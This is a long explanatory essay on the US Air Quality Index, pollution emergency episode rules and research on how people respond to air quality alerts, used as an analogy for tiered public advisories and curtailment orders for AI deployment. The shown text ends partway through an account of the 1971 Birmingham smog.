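# Would tiered public advisories for AI deployment work as the Air Quality Index and its emergency orders do?

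## What does the Air Quality Index trigger, and how might that apply to AI?

Agencies across the United States use the Air Quality Index (AQI) to tell the public how polluted the air is. The index converts measured concentrations of common pollutants (ozone, particles of two sizes, carbon monoxide, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide) into one number. Each range of numbers has a colour and a label, from green and "Good" to maroon and "Hazardous". The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the formula, and state, local and tribal agencies run monitors and publish the results.

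A second set of federal rules, older than the index, covers air pollution emergencies. It requires many states to have plans for making large polluters, such as power stations and refineries, cut their emissions temporarily when the air turns dangerous. An AQI colour triggers advice and appeals, while orders to polluters depend on different thresholds and an official has to declare them separately. Air quality is attractive as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI) because the two sets of rules seem to form a single scale from advice to orders, but they do so only in part.

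EPA created the index because cities were using many different local scales. *Air Quality Index Reporting* (1999), the EPA rule that gave the AQI its present name and colours, describes in its preamble a 1970s study of 55 urban areas in the United States and Canada. These areas used 14 different indices with different cautionary messages, so in effect there were 55 different indices. EPA introduced a uniform scale for voluntary use in 1976, called the Pollutant Standards Index, and set reporting requirements in 1979. Agencies must now publish the AQI every day for every metropolitan area of more than 350,000 people.

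### From concentration to colour

The method of calculation appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Air Quality Index (AQI) and Daily Reporting* (the Code is the standing collection of federal agencies' rules). For each pollutant, an agency takes the highest concentration at any monitor in its area, averaged over a set period: 24 hours for particles, usually eight hours for ozone. It drops the surplus decimals. It then finds the two breakpoints on either side of the reading, meaning the concentrations at which a band of the index begins and ends, and interpolates between them in a straight line:

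I = (I_high − I_low) ÷ (C_high − C_low) × (C − C_low) + I_low

Here C is the reading, C_low and C_high are the breakpoints around it, and I_low and I_high are the index values for those breakpoints. The result, rounded to a whole number, is the pollutant's sub-index.

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks no more than 2.5 micrometres across, like those in soot and smoke. Suppose their 24-hour average is 45.0 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). That lies between the breakpoints 35.5 and 55.4, which correspond to index values of 101 and 150. The index therefore rises 49 points over 19.9 µg/m³, or about 2.46 points per µg/m³. The reading is 9.5 µg/m³ above the lower breakpoint, which adds 23.4 points to 101 and gives a rounded sub-index of 124, in the orange band.

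EPA chooses the breakpoints and has changed them. The current set for fine particles took effect on 6 May 2024, and EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024) lists the old and new values. The top of the green band fell from 12.0 to 9.0 µg/m³ to match a stricter annual standard. The start of the purple band fell from 150.5 to 125.5, and the start of the maroon band from 250.5 to 225.5. EPA left the orange band alone because it had kept the 24-hour standard of 35 µg/m³, so a reading of 45.0 scores 124 under either version. But a reading of 130, which used to score 189 (red), now scores 205 (purple).

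In June 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a request from the Trump administration's EPA to abandon the annual standard behind the new green band, as Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. The ruling leaves the standard in place for now, and the 2024 breakpoints were still in the Code in September 2026.

The index does not rise in proportion to pollution. If fine particles double from 45 to 90 µg/m³, the sub-index rises only from 124 to 175, because the red band covers a much wider range of concentrations than the orange one. The top of the scale rested for years on weak evidence. EPA's *Proposed Revisions to Air Quality Index and Appendix G for PM2.5* (2023), a set of slides for state officials, traces the old concentration for an index of 500 to deaths in the London fog of 1952, when nobody measured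 fine particles separately. EPA has since lowered that concentration from 500 µg/m³ to about 325.

An agency reports the highest of its sub-indices as the AQI and names the pollutant responsible. In the regulation's example, a reading of 210 µg/m³ for particles up to 10 micrometres across (PM10) gives a sub-index of 128, one-hour ozone gives 140 and eight-hour ozone gives 206, so the AQI is 206. (The example uses older ozone breakpoints. On the regulation's current table, the eight-hour reading gives 226. Both values are in the purple range.) Because the agency doesn't add the sub-indices together, a day with three elevated pollutants can get the same AQI as a day with one.

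Each colour stands for a judgement about health. Idaho's environmental agency, Idaho DEQ, describes the six judgements to residents in much the same words as the table below.

| Band | Index | Fine particles, 24-hour average (µg/m³) | Health risk, after Idaho DEQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, Good | 0–50 | 0.0–9.0 | Little or none |
| Yellow, Moderate | 51–100 | 9.1–35.4 | Possible risk for unusually sensitive people |
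| Orange, Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 | Sensitive groups may notice effects; the general public is less likely to |
| Red, Unhealthy | 151–200 | 55.5–125.4 | Some of the general public may notice effects; sensitive groups may have more serious ones |
| Purple, Very Unhealthy | 201–300 | 125.5–225.4 | Health alert: higher risk for everyone |
| Maroon, Hazardous | 301 and above | 225.5 and above | Health warning of emergency conditions |

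Sensitive groups are people whom a pollutant harms at lower levels than it harms others, and they vary by pollutant. For ozone they include children, adults who are active outdoors and people with lung disease. For particles they include older adults, children and people with heart or lung disease. Federal rules require agencies to publish the label and, when the index is above 100, to name the sensitive groups. Advice on what to do is optional in the daily report, but agencies give it in practice. According to *Action Days* on AirNow, the national website for air quality data, sensitive groups should cut down on prolonged or heavy outdoor exertion on orange days, and everyone should reduce exposure on red days.

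EPA created the orange band in 1999 by splitting an older "unhealthful" category. Some environmental groups and several states wanted red as soon as the air exceeded the standard. They noted that up to 30 percent of the population could count as sensitive to ozone, and one group observed that broadcasters paid little attention until a forecast reached "code red". Other state agencies worried that frequent red warnings would lose their effect. One expected the public to grow indifferent after 20, 30 or more red days in a season, and another had counted 54 days over the new ozone standard in the previous year. EPA agreed with them. It reasoned that air just above the standard was unlikely to harm most healthy people, and that repeated alarms out of proportion to any symptoms could weaken the index's influence on behaviour. Red therefore begins where the general public starts to be at risk,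 partly because EPA wanted to use it sparingly.

The daily AQI, the compulsory part of the system, describes the previous day's air, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to go running. Federal rules recommend forecasts and same-day readings but don't require them, yet they make up most of what the public now sees. AirNow estimates a near-real-time index from hourly data for nearly 900 areas. Forecasts spread from five cities in 1997 to more than 300 by 2009, according to EPA's 2009 proposed rule, *Air Quality Index Reporting and Significant Harm Level for Fine Particulate Matter*.

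### Action days

An air quality forecast can lead an agency to call an action day, when it asks the public to limit exposure and cut emissions. There is no single national threshold, so the same forecast can lead to an action day in one state but not in another. According to AirNow, some agencies call an action day when they forecast orange, and many wait for red. Occasionally an agency calls one on a yellow forecast because it expects levels to come close to orange.

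*IDEM Forecasts Air Quality Action Day for Thursday* (2026), from the local radio station WKVI, describes a typical case. On 15 July 2026, Indiana's environmental agency forecast an action day for the next day in three northern regions, which include Gary, South Bend and Fort Wayne. Wildfire smoke was about to arrive from the north in stagnant air. The agency expected fine particles in the red band and ozone in the orange band, and it attributed the action day to the particles. The action day ran from midnight to 11:59 p.m.

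Agencies make two kinds of request on such days, and Michigan's environment department (EGLE) includes both on its *Air Quality Alerts* page. The first is avoidance, which lowers a person's own exposure without reducing pollution, such as keeping windows closed, running a good filter and taking it easy. The second is to pollute less by putting off mowing, refuelling, idling the car or lighting a bonfire. The incentives differ because somebody who stays indoors gets the whole benefit, while somebody who puts off mowing improves the air by an undetectable amount and shares that improvement with the entire region. The second request also depends on the pollution being local. When smoke blows in from elsewhere, as it did in Indiana, a driver in Fort Wayne who combines two errands does almost nothing about the main problem.

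Both requests are voluntary. EPA's archived page *Air Quality Action Days* describes "simple, voluntary actions" that a community can take. There is some regulatory pressure behind them, though. In 1999 EPA noted that these programs often began with local governments and businesses worried about nonattainment, the legal status of an area that fails a federal air standard, which brings restrictions, extra controls and costs. A business that helps keep ozone down on a few bad days in July may help its area avoid stricter regulation later. Some places have gone further. WKVI reported that certain Indiana municipalities restrict open burning on action days, so a forecast there triggers a binding rule.

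### The separate ladder for polluters

Orders to industry have a different legal source. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, gives EPA emergency powers and requires states to have comparable powers and contingency plans for using them. Subpart H of Part 51 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out what those plans must contain. Its *Classification of regions for episode plans* sorts regions by how bad their air gets. For particles, a region is Priority I if its 24-hour maximum exceeds 325 µg/m³ or its annual mean exceeds 95, and Priority II if its maximum is between 150 and 325 or its annual mean is between 60 and 95. Cleaner regions are Priority III and need no plan. EPA may also exempt areas that meet the national standards.

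In a Priority I region, the plan must keep pollution from reaching a "significant harm level", which for PM10 is 600 µg/m³ averaged over 24 hours. EPA defines these levels as concentrations that present an imminent and substantial endangerment to the public. Every plan must have at least two stages, provide for a public announcement whenever a stage is in effect, and specify what polluters must do at each stage. Priority I plans must also provide for inspections of polluters and for lines of communication to officials, major sources and the news media.

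Appendix L in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Example Regulations for Prevention of Air Pollution Emergency Episodes*, provides a model of such a plan. States must have plans, but according to the appendix's opening paragraph, they need not adopt this one. Its requirements bind a factory only where a state has written them, or something like them, into its own law.

The model begins with a watch, an internal stage that the air pollution department enters when the National Weather Service advises that the air is stagnating. At the three episode levels that follow (alert, warning and emergency), polluters must by law cut emissions.

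| Stage | PM10, 24-hour average (µg/m³) | Drivers | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | No figure; a forecast of stagnant air | No change | No change |
| Alert | 350 | "Should" give up unnecessary driving | Must make a substantial cut by curtailing, postponing or deferring production |
| Warning | 420 | "Must" drive less, by car pools and public transport | Must make the maximum cut, at the price of reasonable economic hardship if need be |
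| Emergency | 500 | May not drive, except in emergencies with police approval | Must stop emitting as far as they can without injuring people or damaging equipment |

The most instructive contrast in the model is between the last two columns, where large sources have binding duties from the first level, while drivers have only a recommendation. The wording for drivers moves from "should" to "must" and then to a ban. At the alert stage, a coal-fired power station must switch to fuel with less ash and sulfur, shift some generation to plants outside the area, and limit dirty maintenance such as soot blowing to the hours between noon and four, when turbulence disperses the smoke best. Individuals have some early duties too, since the model bans open burning by anyone at all three levels, but the early burden falls mainly on a short list of named industries that officials can find and inspect.

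At the emergency level, the duties apply to nearly everyone. Under the model rules, schools, banks, barber shops, cinemas, most shops and most government offices must close, but pharmacies, food shops and services vital to public safety may stay open.

These measures start only when the director of the state agency declares the stage. A high enough reading at a single monitoring site can qualify, but officials must also expect the weather to keep the pollution at that level for twelve hours or more, or to make it rise. For ozone, which rises and falls with the sun, they must instead find that the situation is likely to recur within 24 hours. The purpose is clearly to avoid shutting a refinery because of a brief spike that would have cleared before the shutdown was complete.

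Episodes also end gradually. A stage remains in effect until the air no longer meets its criteria, and then the next lower stage applies. An emergency is followed by a warning and then an alert, so factories resume operations in steps.

Standby plans, which state in advance what a polluter will cut at each episode level, make quick action possible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations model, every source on the list must have a written plan that identifies the sources of pollution on the site, the approximate size of the reduction and how the operator will achieve it. During an episode, the operator must keep the plan on the premises for inspectors. The director can demand a copy within 30 days, reject an inadequate plan and order a better one, and require plans from polluters outside the listed industries. If only a few plants have caused the problem, the director can activate their plans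 without restricting the rest of the region.

The model also accounts for plants that cannot stop quickly. At the warning level, industries that need considerable lead time to shut down, such as petroleum refining, glass and paper, must cut emissions as much as they can. Industries that need little, such as mineral processing and grain, must stop emitting as far as safety allows. Primary metals and chemicals appear on both lists, presumably because lead time differs from plant to plant.

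### Where the two ladders touch

No AQI band triggers an order to a polluter under the federal rules. Appendix L and Subpart H use concentrations and forecasts and do not mention the index. The two systems once shared their numbers, however. EPA's *Air Quality Index Reporting* (1998), the proposal that led to the 1999 rule, describes the older index's values of 200, 300 and 400 as the basis for the alert, warning and emergency levels, with 500 set at the significant harm level. Those four values corresponded to PM10 concentrations of 350, 420, 500 and 600 µg/m³ and one-hour ozone concentrations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 parts per million, which were also the episode and significant harm levels. "Basis" may have the order backwards, since EPA issued its first significant harm levels in 1971 and the index only in 1976.

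The index had no legal force over industry. In May 1999 a court sent the new ozone and particle standards back to EPA on constitutional grounds, but the agency still wanted to go ahead with the index. It argued that the AQI "has no bearing on pollution control requirements for specific sources" and is in effect a way to pass on medical advice. That argument suited EPA at the time, but it is consistent with the text of the emergency rules.

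The alignment has since loosened, though it roughly holds for PM10. On today's breakpoints, the alert level of 350 µg/m³ corresponds to an index of 198, at the top of the red band, and the warning level of 420 corresponds to 294, near the top of purple. The emergency level of 500 corresponds to 384, in the middle of the maroon band, which no longer has a breakpoint at 400.

The federal rules have no levels to align with for fine particles, the pollutant behind the Indiana forecast. In 1998 EPA said that its coming revision of the emergency program would include a significant harm level for them, and in 2009 it proposed one of 500 µg/m³. But the current Code of Federal Regulations contains no such level, and its list of significant harm levels has not been amended since 1987. Appendix L has no alert, warning or emergency figure for fine particles either. A state could still write one into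 its own plan.

Suppose that the air holds 300 µg/m³ of fine particles and nothing coarser. The public index would be about 449, well into the maroon category. PM10 includes fine particles, so it would also be 300, which is 50 short of an alert. Residents would see a health warning of emergency conditions before the model rules required any factory to change anything. Coarser dust in the same air would raise PM10, and enough of it would bring PM10 to the alert level. A lower trigger might achieve little when the particles come from a wildfire. EPA wrote in 2009 that emergency plans are not meant to control wildfires, which fire agencies handle, and the one reading above 500 µg/m³ that it had found between October 2003 and October 2006 came from wildfire smoke in Fairbanks, Alaska.

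### A ladder for AI

A comparable scheme for AI would have three steps. A public body would publish a danger level with advice for the people exposed, then ask companies for voluntary restraint, as agencies do on an action day. Finally, officials would order curtailment, a temporary cut in an activity because of present danger. The companies would be developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which use models in a product or process, as a bank does when it runs its customer service on another firm's model. One company can be both. Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which come from a small number of developers. If such a model runs only on computers that its developer controls, the developer is in something like the position of the power station under Appendix L, because officials can identify it and it could write a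 standby plan for slowing or stopping the service. A deployer could switch off only its own use of the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot withdraw copies already in circulation, so curtailing them would mean reaching each person or firm that runs one.

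## Do people act on air quality warnings?

The first two steps of an AI ladder, public advice and voluntary restraint, would work only if people acted without being ordered to. Air quality agencies have made both kinds of request for decades, and researchers have measured the response in cities from Atlanta to Seoul. Many people protect themselves, especially when it is easy. Far fewer change their habits to keep the air cleaner for others, and some warnings may have increased traffic.

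### Isolating the effect of a warning

Comparing days with and without a warning gives a misleading answer. Ozone forms in heat and sunlight, so smoggy days often have good weather for an outing. Parks might be fuller on a day with a warning than on a cool, grey day with clean air, even if the warning kept thousands of people at home.

Several of the best studies avoid this problem by looking at the threshold where an agency starts to issue warnings. Suppose that the threshold is a forecast of 0.20 parts per million (ppm) of ozone. A day with a forecast of 0.19 and a day with a forecast of 0.20 have nearly the same air and weather, but only the second brings a warning on television. If attendance at a zoo changes smoothly as forecasts rise and then drops suddenly at 0.20, the warning is the likeliest cause, because nothing else changes suddenly at that point. Economists call this a regression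 discontinuity design. In its simplest form they estimate:

log(attendance) = a × warning + g(forecast) + other factors

Here "warning" is 1 on days with a warning and 0 on other days, g is a smooth curve that relates attendance to the forecast, and the other factors include weather, holidays and the day of the week. The number a is the size of the jump, so a = −0.15 means attendance drops by roughly 15 percent. The method measures the effect only for days near the threshold, and only what the warning adds to what people already knew from the published index or the look of the sky.

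### Staying out of bad air

Southern California in the 1990s suited this method because it had so many high-ozone days. State law required a public "smog alert" when the ozone forecast reached 0.20 ppm, the same concentration as the alert stage in EPA's model emergency rules. Television and radio stations announced the alerts, and officials contacted schools directly. Neidell (2008), in *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health*, compared daily attendance from 1989 to 1997 at the Los Angeles Zoo and the Griffith Park Observatory, both outdoor attractions. At the threshold, attendance fell by 12 to 13 percent at the zoo and by 6 percent at the observatory. The observatory result is less secure, because a simpler version of the model gave a fall of only 3 percent, which was not statistically significant. A smaller response there makes sense, because the observatory stays open until 10 p.m.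 and ozone falls in the evening.

The people with the most to gain responded most to air quality warnings. Zoo attendance fell by 19 to 24 percent among children and older people, and by 19 percent among members of the zoo's association, who mostly live nearby and can easily come another day.

Neidell also found signs of this behaviour in hospital records. Without accounting for alerts and forecasts, he estimated that a rise of 0.01 ppm in average ozone over five days was associated with 1.09 percent more asthma admissions among 5- to 19-year-olds. Accounting for them raised the estimate to 2.88 percent. This gap would appear if families kept children indoors on the worst days, hiding part of ozone's harm. For adults aged 20 to 64, the two estimates were about the same, which suggests that most of them carried on as usual.

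The response in Los Angeles faded quickly when alerts came on consecutive days. Graff Zivin and Neidell (2008), in *Days of Haze*, used the same attendance records but let the effect of an alert depend on whether there had been one the day before. On the first day of an episode, attendance fell by 15 percent at the zoo and 8 percent at the observatory. On the second day, it fell by 5 percent at the zoo and did not fall at the observatory, and neither effect was statistically significant. By the third day, the effect at the zoo was gone. After one day without an alert, a new alert cut zoo attendance by 18 percent, about as much as a first alert did.

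People often call this pattern warning fatigue. That could mean that they stop listening, or that they still believe the warning but find a second day indoors harder to bear than the first. Graff Zivin and Neidell favour the second explanation, in which a day out between alerts lets families do what they had postponed and makes them willing to postpone again. Lost trust does not easily explain the quick recovery, because one day without an alert would do little to restore trust. Less news coverage on the second day could also explain the fading, but only if coverage then recovered as quickly as people's response did. Older people and children under two also seemed to keep responding longer than other adults, although those estimates are imprecise.

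The two economists suggest that when two days of bad air are coming, an agency might do better to issue an alert only for the worse one. That requires forecasts accurate enough to show which day will be worse.

*Alerts Work! Air Quality Warnings and Cycling* (Heyes, Rivers and Saberian, 2015) compared cycling in Sydney on days with and without a state health alert, using automatic counters at 26 points on the city's cycle paths. The data covered 1,831 days between 2008 and 2013, only 25 of which had alerts. Cycling was 14 percent lower on alert days, after adjustment for weather, season and measured air quality.

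Measured air quality is hard to adjust for because the air gets worse when cyclists switch to cars. The researchers therefore made further estimates using distant bushfires, which pollute Sydney's air regardless of how many people cycle. Two versions of this calculation gave falls in cycling of 29 and 35 percent, and a third gave 13 percent. Because these estimates vary so widely, about 14 percent is the safer figure. The drop was larger on leisure routes than on commuter routes. On the second of two alert days it shrank to a statistically insignificant 5 percent, though Sydney had only seven such cases.

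In a smaller study in Atlanta, *Smoggy with a Chance of Altruism* (Noonan 2014), student observers recorded who passed two spots in a large central park on 35 summer days, seven of them with ozone alerts. The number of people did not change at the alert threshold, but the share who were exercising was 16 to 33 percentage points lower, compared with about 43 percent near the threshold. The proportion of older people fell by about 5 points. Some joggers apparently slowed to a walk, as the official advice recommends. With only seven alert days and effects this large, the direction is more believable than the size.

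However, Heyes and colleagues noted that most published studies at the time had found no significant effect of alerts on behaviour. They cite Sexton (2011), who found in American time diaries that people spent 18 fewer minutes on vigorous outdoor activity on alert days. But Noonan, using diaries from the same survey in 2011, found no significant effect on adults' evening sports.

Studies of whether the advice protects health have found different results in different countries. In *Effect of air quality alerts on human health* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues applied the threshold method to Toronto, following 2.6 million people from 2003 to 2012. They examined deaths from heart and lung disease, and hospital visits for heart attack, heart failure, stroke, asthma and chronic lung disease. Emergency visits for asthma fell by 25 percent on alert days, as The Varsity's *Air quality alerts aren't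 enough to protect public health* (2018) reported, and no other outcome changed significantly. With that many outcomes tested, one can appear significant by chance, but the asthma result is plausible because a few hours of exposure can set off an attack and because it agrees with Neidell's findings in Los Angeles.

Toronto's ozone alerts may have offered people less benefit than California's. Heyes and colleagues describe a study of Ontario by Ward (2015), who found no significant effect on health in most age groups and a small one among people over 65. They point out that Ontario issued ozone alerts at 50 parts per billion, while California issued them at 200. A person who stays indoors at the lower level gives up the same afternoon for a smaller benefit.

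South Korea's results are much stronger. According to *Bounds, Benefits, and Bad Air*, which uses the threshold method, an alert cut spending on respiratory care for young people by 30 percent and on cardiovascular care for adults by 23 percent. The paper puts the benefits of the national system, which covers more than 51 million people, at no less than 7.1 times its costs. The cardiovascular result conflicts with Toronto's, and nobody has reconciled the two. Changes in behaviour in Seoul look more like those elsewhere. *The Effects of Particulate Matter Alert on Urban Park Visitation in Seoul* reports 11.8 percent fewer park visitors when the particle alert was "Bad", a fall that did not occur at similar pollution levels before the alerts began. Earlier research found no change at the city's palaces and national museum, perhaps because people cancel a casual walk more readily than a planned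 outing. The park paper also cites a study in which warnings sent to mobile phones reduced the number of respiratory patients by 8.6 percent.

### Wildfire smoke and unequal responses

The newest studies use phone data to track how people respond to smoke. Berestycki and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral Responses to Wildfire Smoke*, analysed location data from 163,000 phones during California's 2018 fire season. In extreme smoke, people spent an average of 40 more minutes at home and 19 fewer minutes at work than on days with little pollution, according to UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine. Overall movement fell by 3 to 5 percent. Forty extra minutes at home is a modest response to such bad air. People could also see and smell the smoke, so the findings do not show how many would have acted on a warning alone.

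People reacted only once the smoke had become a health risk, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A team has studied how people react to smoke from wildfires*. In 2024, EPA lowered the concentrations at which the purple and maroon bands start, but an earlier warning helps only if people respond to the colour before the smoke is bad enough to make them react anyway.

Education was the only demographic characteristic that made a significant difference in California, where residents of better-educated neighbourhoods increased their time at home about five times as much as residents of less-educated ones. Earlier research by Burke and colleagues, described in Chicago Policy Review's *Human Behavior in the Presence of Wildfire Smoke* (2022), found that many responses to smoke depended on income. They also compared 1,520 indoor pollution sensors with nearby outdoor sensors to see how much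 smoke got into different homes. Ozone breaks down quickly indoors, but smoke seeps in, so advice to stay inside protects some households better than others.

Jobs limit people's choices as well. Graff Zivin and Neidell guessed that if families would not skip the zoo two days in a row, farmworkers would be even less able to skip a harvest. *Agricultural Workers Reduce Hours or Move Locations to Avoid Wildfire Smoke* (Dooley, 2024) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis have since used phone data to follow farmworkers in smoke and found that they do cut their hours or move to other sites. So the guess was too pessimistic, although shorter hours can mean less pay, and phone data cannot show whether the worker or the employer made the decision.

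*Exposure or Income?* found that on highly polluted days, informal workers reduced their work less than formal workers did, and they made up less of the lost work on the days that followed. They therefore probably breathed more polluted air and also lost more income. The paper suggests that tight household budgets are part of the reason.

Even people with time and money face trade-offs in avoiding smoke. Closing the windows keeps smoke out but makes a house without air conditioning hotter. Stewart, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral responses to wildfire smoke*, interviewed residents of western Montana about how they protected themselves, and concluded that public health messages need to address smoke and heat together. The interviews also suggested that personal air quality data made people more aware of the risk.

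It is easier to make people aware of air pollution than to get them to act on it. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Human Response to Wildfire Events and PM2.5 Exposure*, found that Californians' online searches about air pollution rose with smoke between 2016 and 2020, but searching alone does not protect anyone. Information can have large effects where people had little of it before. China began publishing real-time air quality readings city by city in 2013 and 2014. According to VoxChina, this changed online searches, daily shopping and housing demand when pollution was high, and the health benefits were worth at least ten times the combined cost of the programme and people's precautions.

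### Asking people to drive less

Agencies also use action days to ask people to pollute less, partly to avoid stricter regulation. A few bad days can decide whether an area meets the federal ozone standard, which depends on the fourth-highest reading in each of three years. Cummings and Walker (2000), in *Measuring the effectiveness of voluntary emission reduction programmes*, explain that states may count voluntary programmes towards compliance only if they have credible evidence that the programmes work. Atlanta's official plan relied on its programme for at least 3 percent of the cuts the city needed. According to Noonan, the plan also referred to a 20 percent reduction in miles driven.

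No study of Atlanta found anything close to that. Cummings and Walker modeled the city's expected traffic for the summer of 1998 and compared it with the actual volume. Traffic on action days in May was 0.2 to 8.9 percent lower than predicted, but the gap could have been noise. Henry and Gordon (2003), in *Driving less for better air*, surveyed residents by telephone about the same summer. By Noonan's account, commuters drove 5.5 fewer miles on alert days, and government employees cut back by more. Heyes and colleagues read the same study as showing no significant change among people who did not work for the government. Both accounts can be right if most of the average reduction came from government staff. People may also underreport their driving during a campaign against it.

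Noonan used 991 household records from travel diaries kept during the 2001 ozone season to test whether driving changed abruptly at the alert threshold. Without the survey's standard weights, households appeared to drive 3 to 18 percent more on alert days. With the weights, they appeared to drive up to 17 percent less. None of these differences was statistically significant. In one version, he dropped two households that had driven more than 500 miles in a day and found a significant fall, but it disappeared when he counted only daytime driving, the kind that can affect that day's ozone. Slightly more households than expected made at least one trip on alert days, a small sign of the opposite effect. Noonan found no reliable evidence that the alerts worked, but his data are too noisy to rule out a cut of a few percent.

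The best evidence that advisories reduce driving comes from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district calls "Spare the Air" days. Cutter and Neidell (2009), in *Voluntary information programs and environmental regulation*, compared days on either side of the threshold for calling one. They also compared changes in Bay Area traffic with those in Southern California, which had no such campaign. Heyes and colleagues report that traffic fell by 3 to 3.5 percent on Spare the Air days, with no significant rise in public transport use. Cutter and Neidell attribute 49 percent of the nitrogen oxides in the Bay Area and two neighbouring valleys to road vehicles. If emissions fall in line with traffic, a 3.5 percent cut in driving removes about 1.7 percent of the region's nitrogen oxides, one of the two main ingredients of ozone.

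*Do air quality alerts reduce traffic?* (Tribby, Miller and colleagues, 2013) analysed ten years of traffic counts from two counties in Utah. On alert days, traffic fell by 2.1 percent in the centre of Salt Lake City but rose by 5.8 percent near the edge of the metropolitan area. People may have driven out of town to escape the bad air, in which case alerts meant to reduce emissions led some people to drive. *Impacts of Area-Wide Air Pollution on Multimodal Traffic Volumes in Utah*, a later study by Singleton, concluded that reducing driving in bad air might take newer or stronger policies.

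### Why people protect themselves more readily than the air

The simplest explanation is that people act when they get the benefit themselves. Neidell tested whether visitors had stayed away from the zoo to protect themselves or to reduce traffic pollution. If they were trying to reduce traffic, carbon monoxide, which comes mainly from cars, should have dropped at the alert threshold, but it did not. Attendance at Dodgers and Angels baseball games, where spectators sit still and mostly watch in the evening, did not fall either. People in Los Angeles were apparently still willing to drive to an outdoor event during a smog alert if it did not involve exertion in the afternoon.

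Noonan points out that the two motives can conflict. A cyclist worried about her own lungs may drive, while a neighbour worried about everyone's air may leave the car at home. In a survey of 44 forecasting agencies, he found that about half of the areas they covered combined advice on avoiding exposure with requests to cut emissions. Households' mileage varied slightly less on alert days. It should have varied more if the two reactions were cancelling out in the average, so cancelling out probably does not explain the result in Atlanta.

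The most serious rival explanation is that some actions are harder to take than others. Slowing from a jog to a walk is easy, whereas leaving the car at home may mean a long bus ride or a missed day's work. A comparison of joggers with drivers therefore mixes the effect of who benefits with the effect of how hard the action is. The studies of avoidance show that difficulty matters even when only the person acting benefits. Sydney's commuters responded less than its leisure cyclists, and informal workers kept working in polluted air. The most revealing test would be whether people comply with easy requests that benefit others, such as refuelling after dark or mowing the lawn a day later, but none of these studies measured that.

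If the main obstacle were a lack of alternatives to driving, free public transport should help. The Bay Area tried it with mixed results. Usage rose greatly on three free days in 2006, but ozone still exceeded the federal standard and the money ran out (Dawid 2006, *Free-Transit On "Bad Air Days" Popular, But Funds Exhausted*). On the first free day of 2007, reporters who made spot checks found commuter numbers about normal or slightly higher (Berg 2007, *Free Transit Day Brings No Boost To Ridership*). Spot checks are weak evidence, and people who ride for free may not otherwise have driven. In Chicago, where riders paid as usual, Welch and colleagues (2005) found no overall change in train use on ozone alert days, though some passengers moved their journeys out of the afternoon.

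Fatigue over several years is harder to assess than fatigue over several days. Henry and Gordon studied the first year of Atlanta's alerts. Noonan found no clear effect three years later and thought the novelty might have worn off. But the two studies used different methods, so comparing them is weak evidence of fatigue. These studies also don't settle the 1999 dispute over frequent red days, since the response in Los Angeles faded within a single episode.

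Inaccurate forecasts seem to have had surprisingly little effect on how people responded to smog alerts. Fewer than 20 percent of the 104 alerts for the zoo's area proved correct, and ozone passed the threshold on 35 other days without an alert. Attendance still fell on alert days, and Neidell found no significant difference in visitors' response to accurate and mistaken alerts. This may be because ordinary people cannot measure ozone. Inaccurate forecasts do more harm when an alert asks for lower emissions, because a cut on the wrong day does not reduce the peaks that decide whether an area meets the standard.

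These results support the self-interest explanation, but not in its strictest form. Traffic in the Bay Area did fall, so some people will give something up for a shared benefit. Public health researchers in Toronto doubted that persuasion was enough even to get people to avoid exposure, and Public Health Ontario's *Air pollution alerts without enforceable actions may be inadequate* (2018) calls the programme's effects limited. Voluntary restraint by an AI company would resemble the request to drive less, because the company would make the sacrifice and the public would share most of the benefit. But a company that runs one of a handful of frontier models cannot tell itself, as a driver can, that its own contribution makes no difference.

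## What happens when officials order polluters to cut back?

Appeals to drive less have cut traffic by a few percent at best. Orders get more out of polluters than requests do. Courts and agencies have occasionally shut polluters down in a crisis, as in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1971, and several places now also require cuts whenever pollution reaches a set level. But according to the best measurements, orders reduce pollution by only 10 to 20 percent, and officials in Delhi and Beijing have hesitated to impose them.

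### Birmingham, November 1971

Birmingham's steel mills and foundries stood in a valley where the air often stagnates. On the night of Monday 15 November 1971, an inversion, a layer of warm air above cooler air, trapped the smoke over the city. Time magazine described a reddish-brown sky. *Another Look at the Air Pollution Crisis in Birmingham* (Walpole 1974) gives a nearly hour-by-hour account of what followed. Walpole represented the Justice Department in the case, so this is the government's version.

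The federal alert level for particles was then 375 µg/m³, the warning level 625 and the emergency level 875. Today's levels are lower partly because they cover only PM10, while the instruments used then also caught coarser dust. On 16 November two measurements in the Birmingham area were 722 and 771, and forecasters expected at least two more days of the same weather. The Jefferson County Department of Health used its own records to identify the largest emitters and wrote to 23 companies. It urged drastic reductions and suggested that an overall cut of about 60 percent was justified.

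The companies offered very little, and some of the largest did not estimate what they would cut. The next day's readings were 728, 758 and 725.

The county had no stronger measure available, because its regulations did not authorise immediate action and Alabama's new air pollution law depended on a commission that had no members yet. *A Toast To Clean Air*, by the Birmingham clean air group GASP, attributes the delay to Governor George Wallace, who seemed in no hurry to appoint any.

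New York had also relied on goodwill in its smog of November 1966. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, officials declared the first stage of a three-stage emergency, which involved only appeals for voluntary cooperation. The response was better than Birmingham's. The utilities switched from coal and oil to natural gas and the city shut its own incinerators, but it was a change in the weather that ended the smog.

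Federal and local officials in Birmingham met on 17 November and agreed that somebody had to act. Early that evening, the EPA, which was less than a year old, asked the Justice Department to go to court. Lawyers spent the next five or six hours drafting a request for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant before hearing the other side. They attached three sworn statements. A doctor said that more than 700 µg/m³ for two days in a row would endanger a significant part of the population, a county official gave the pollution readings, and a meteorologist said that the inversion would last at least another day.

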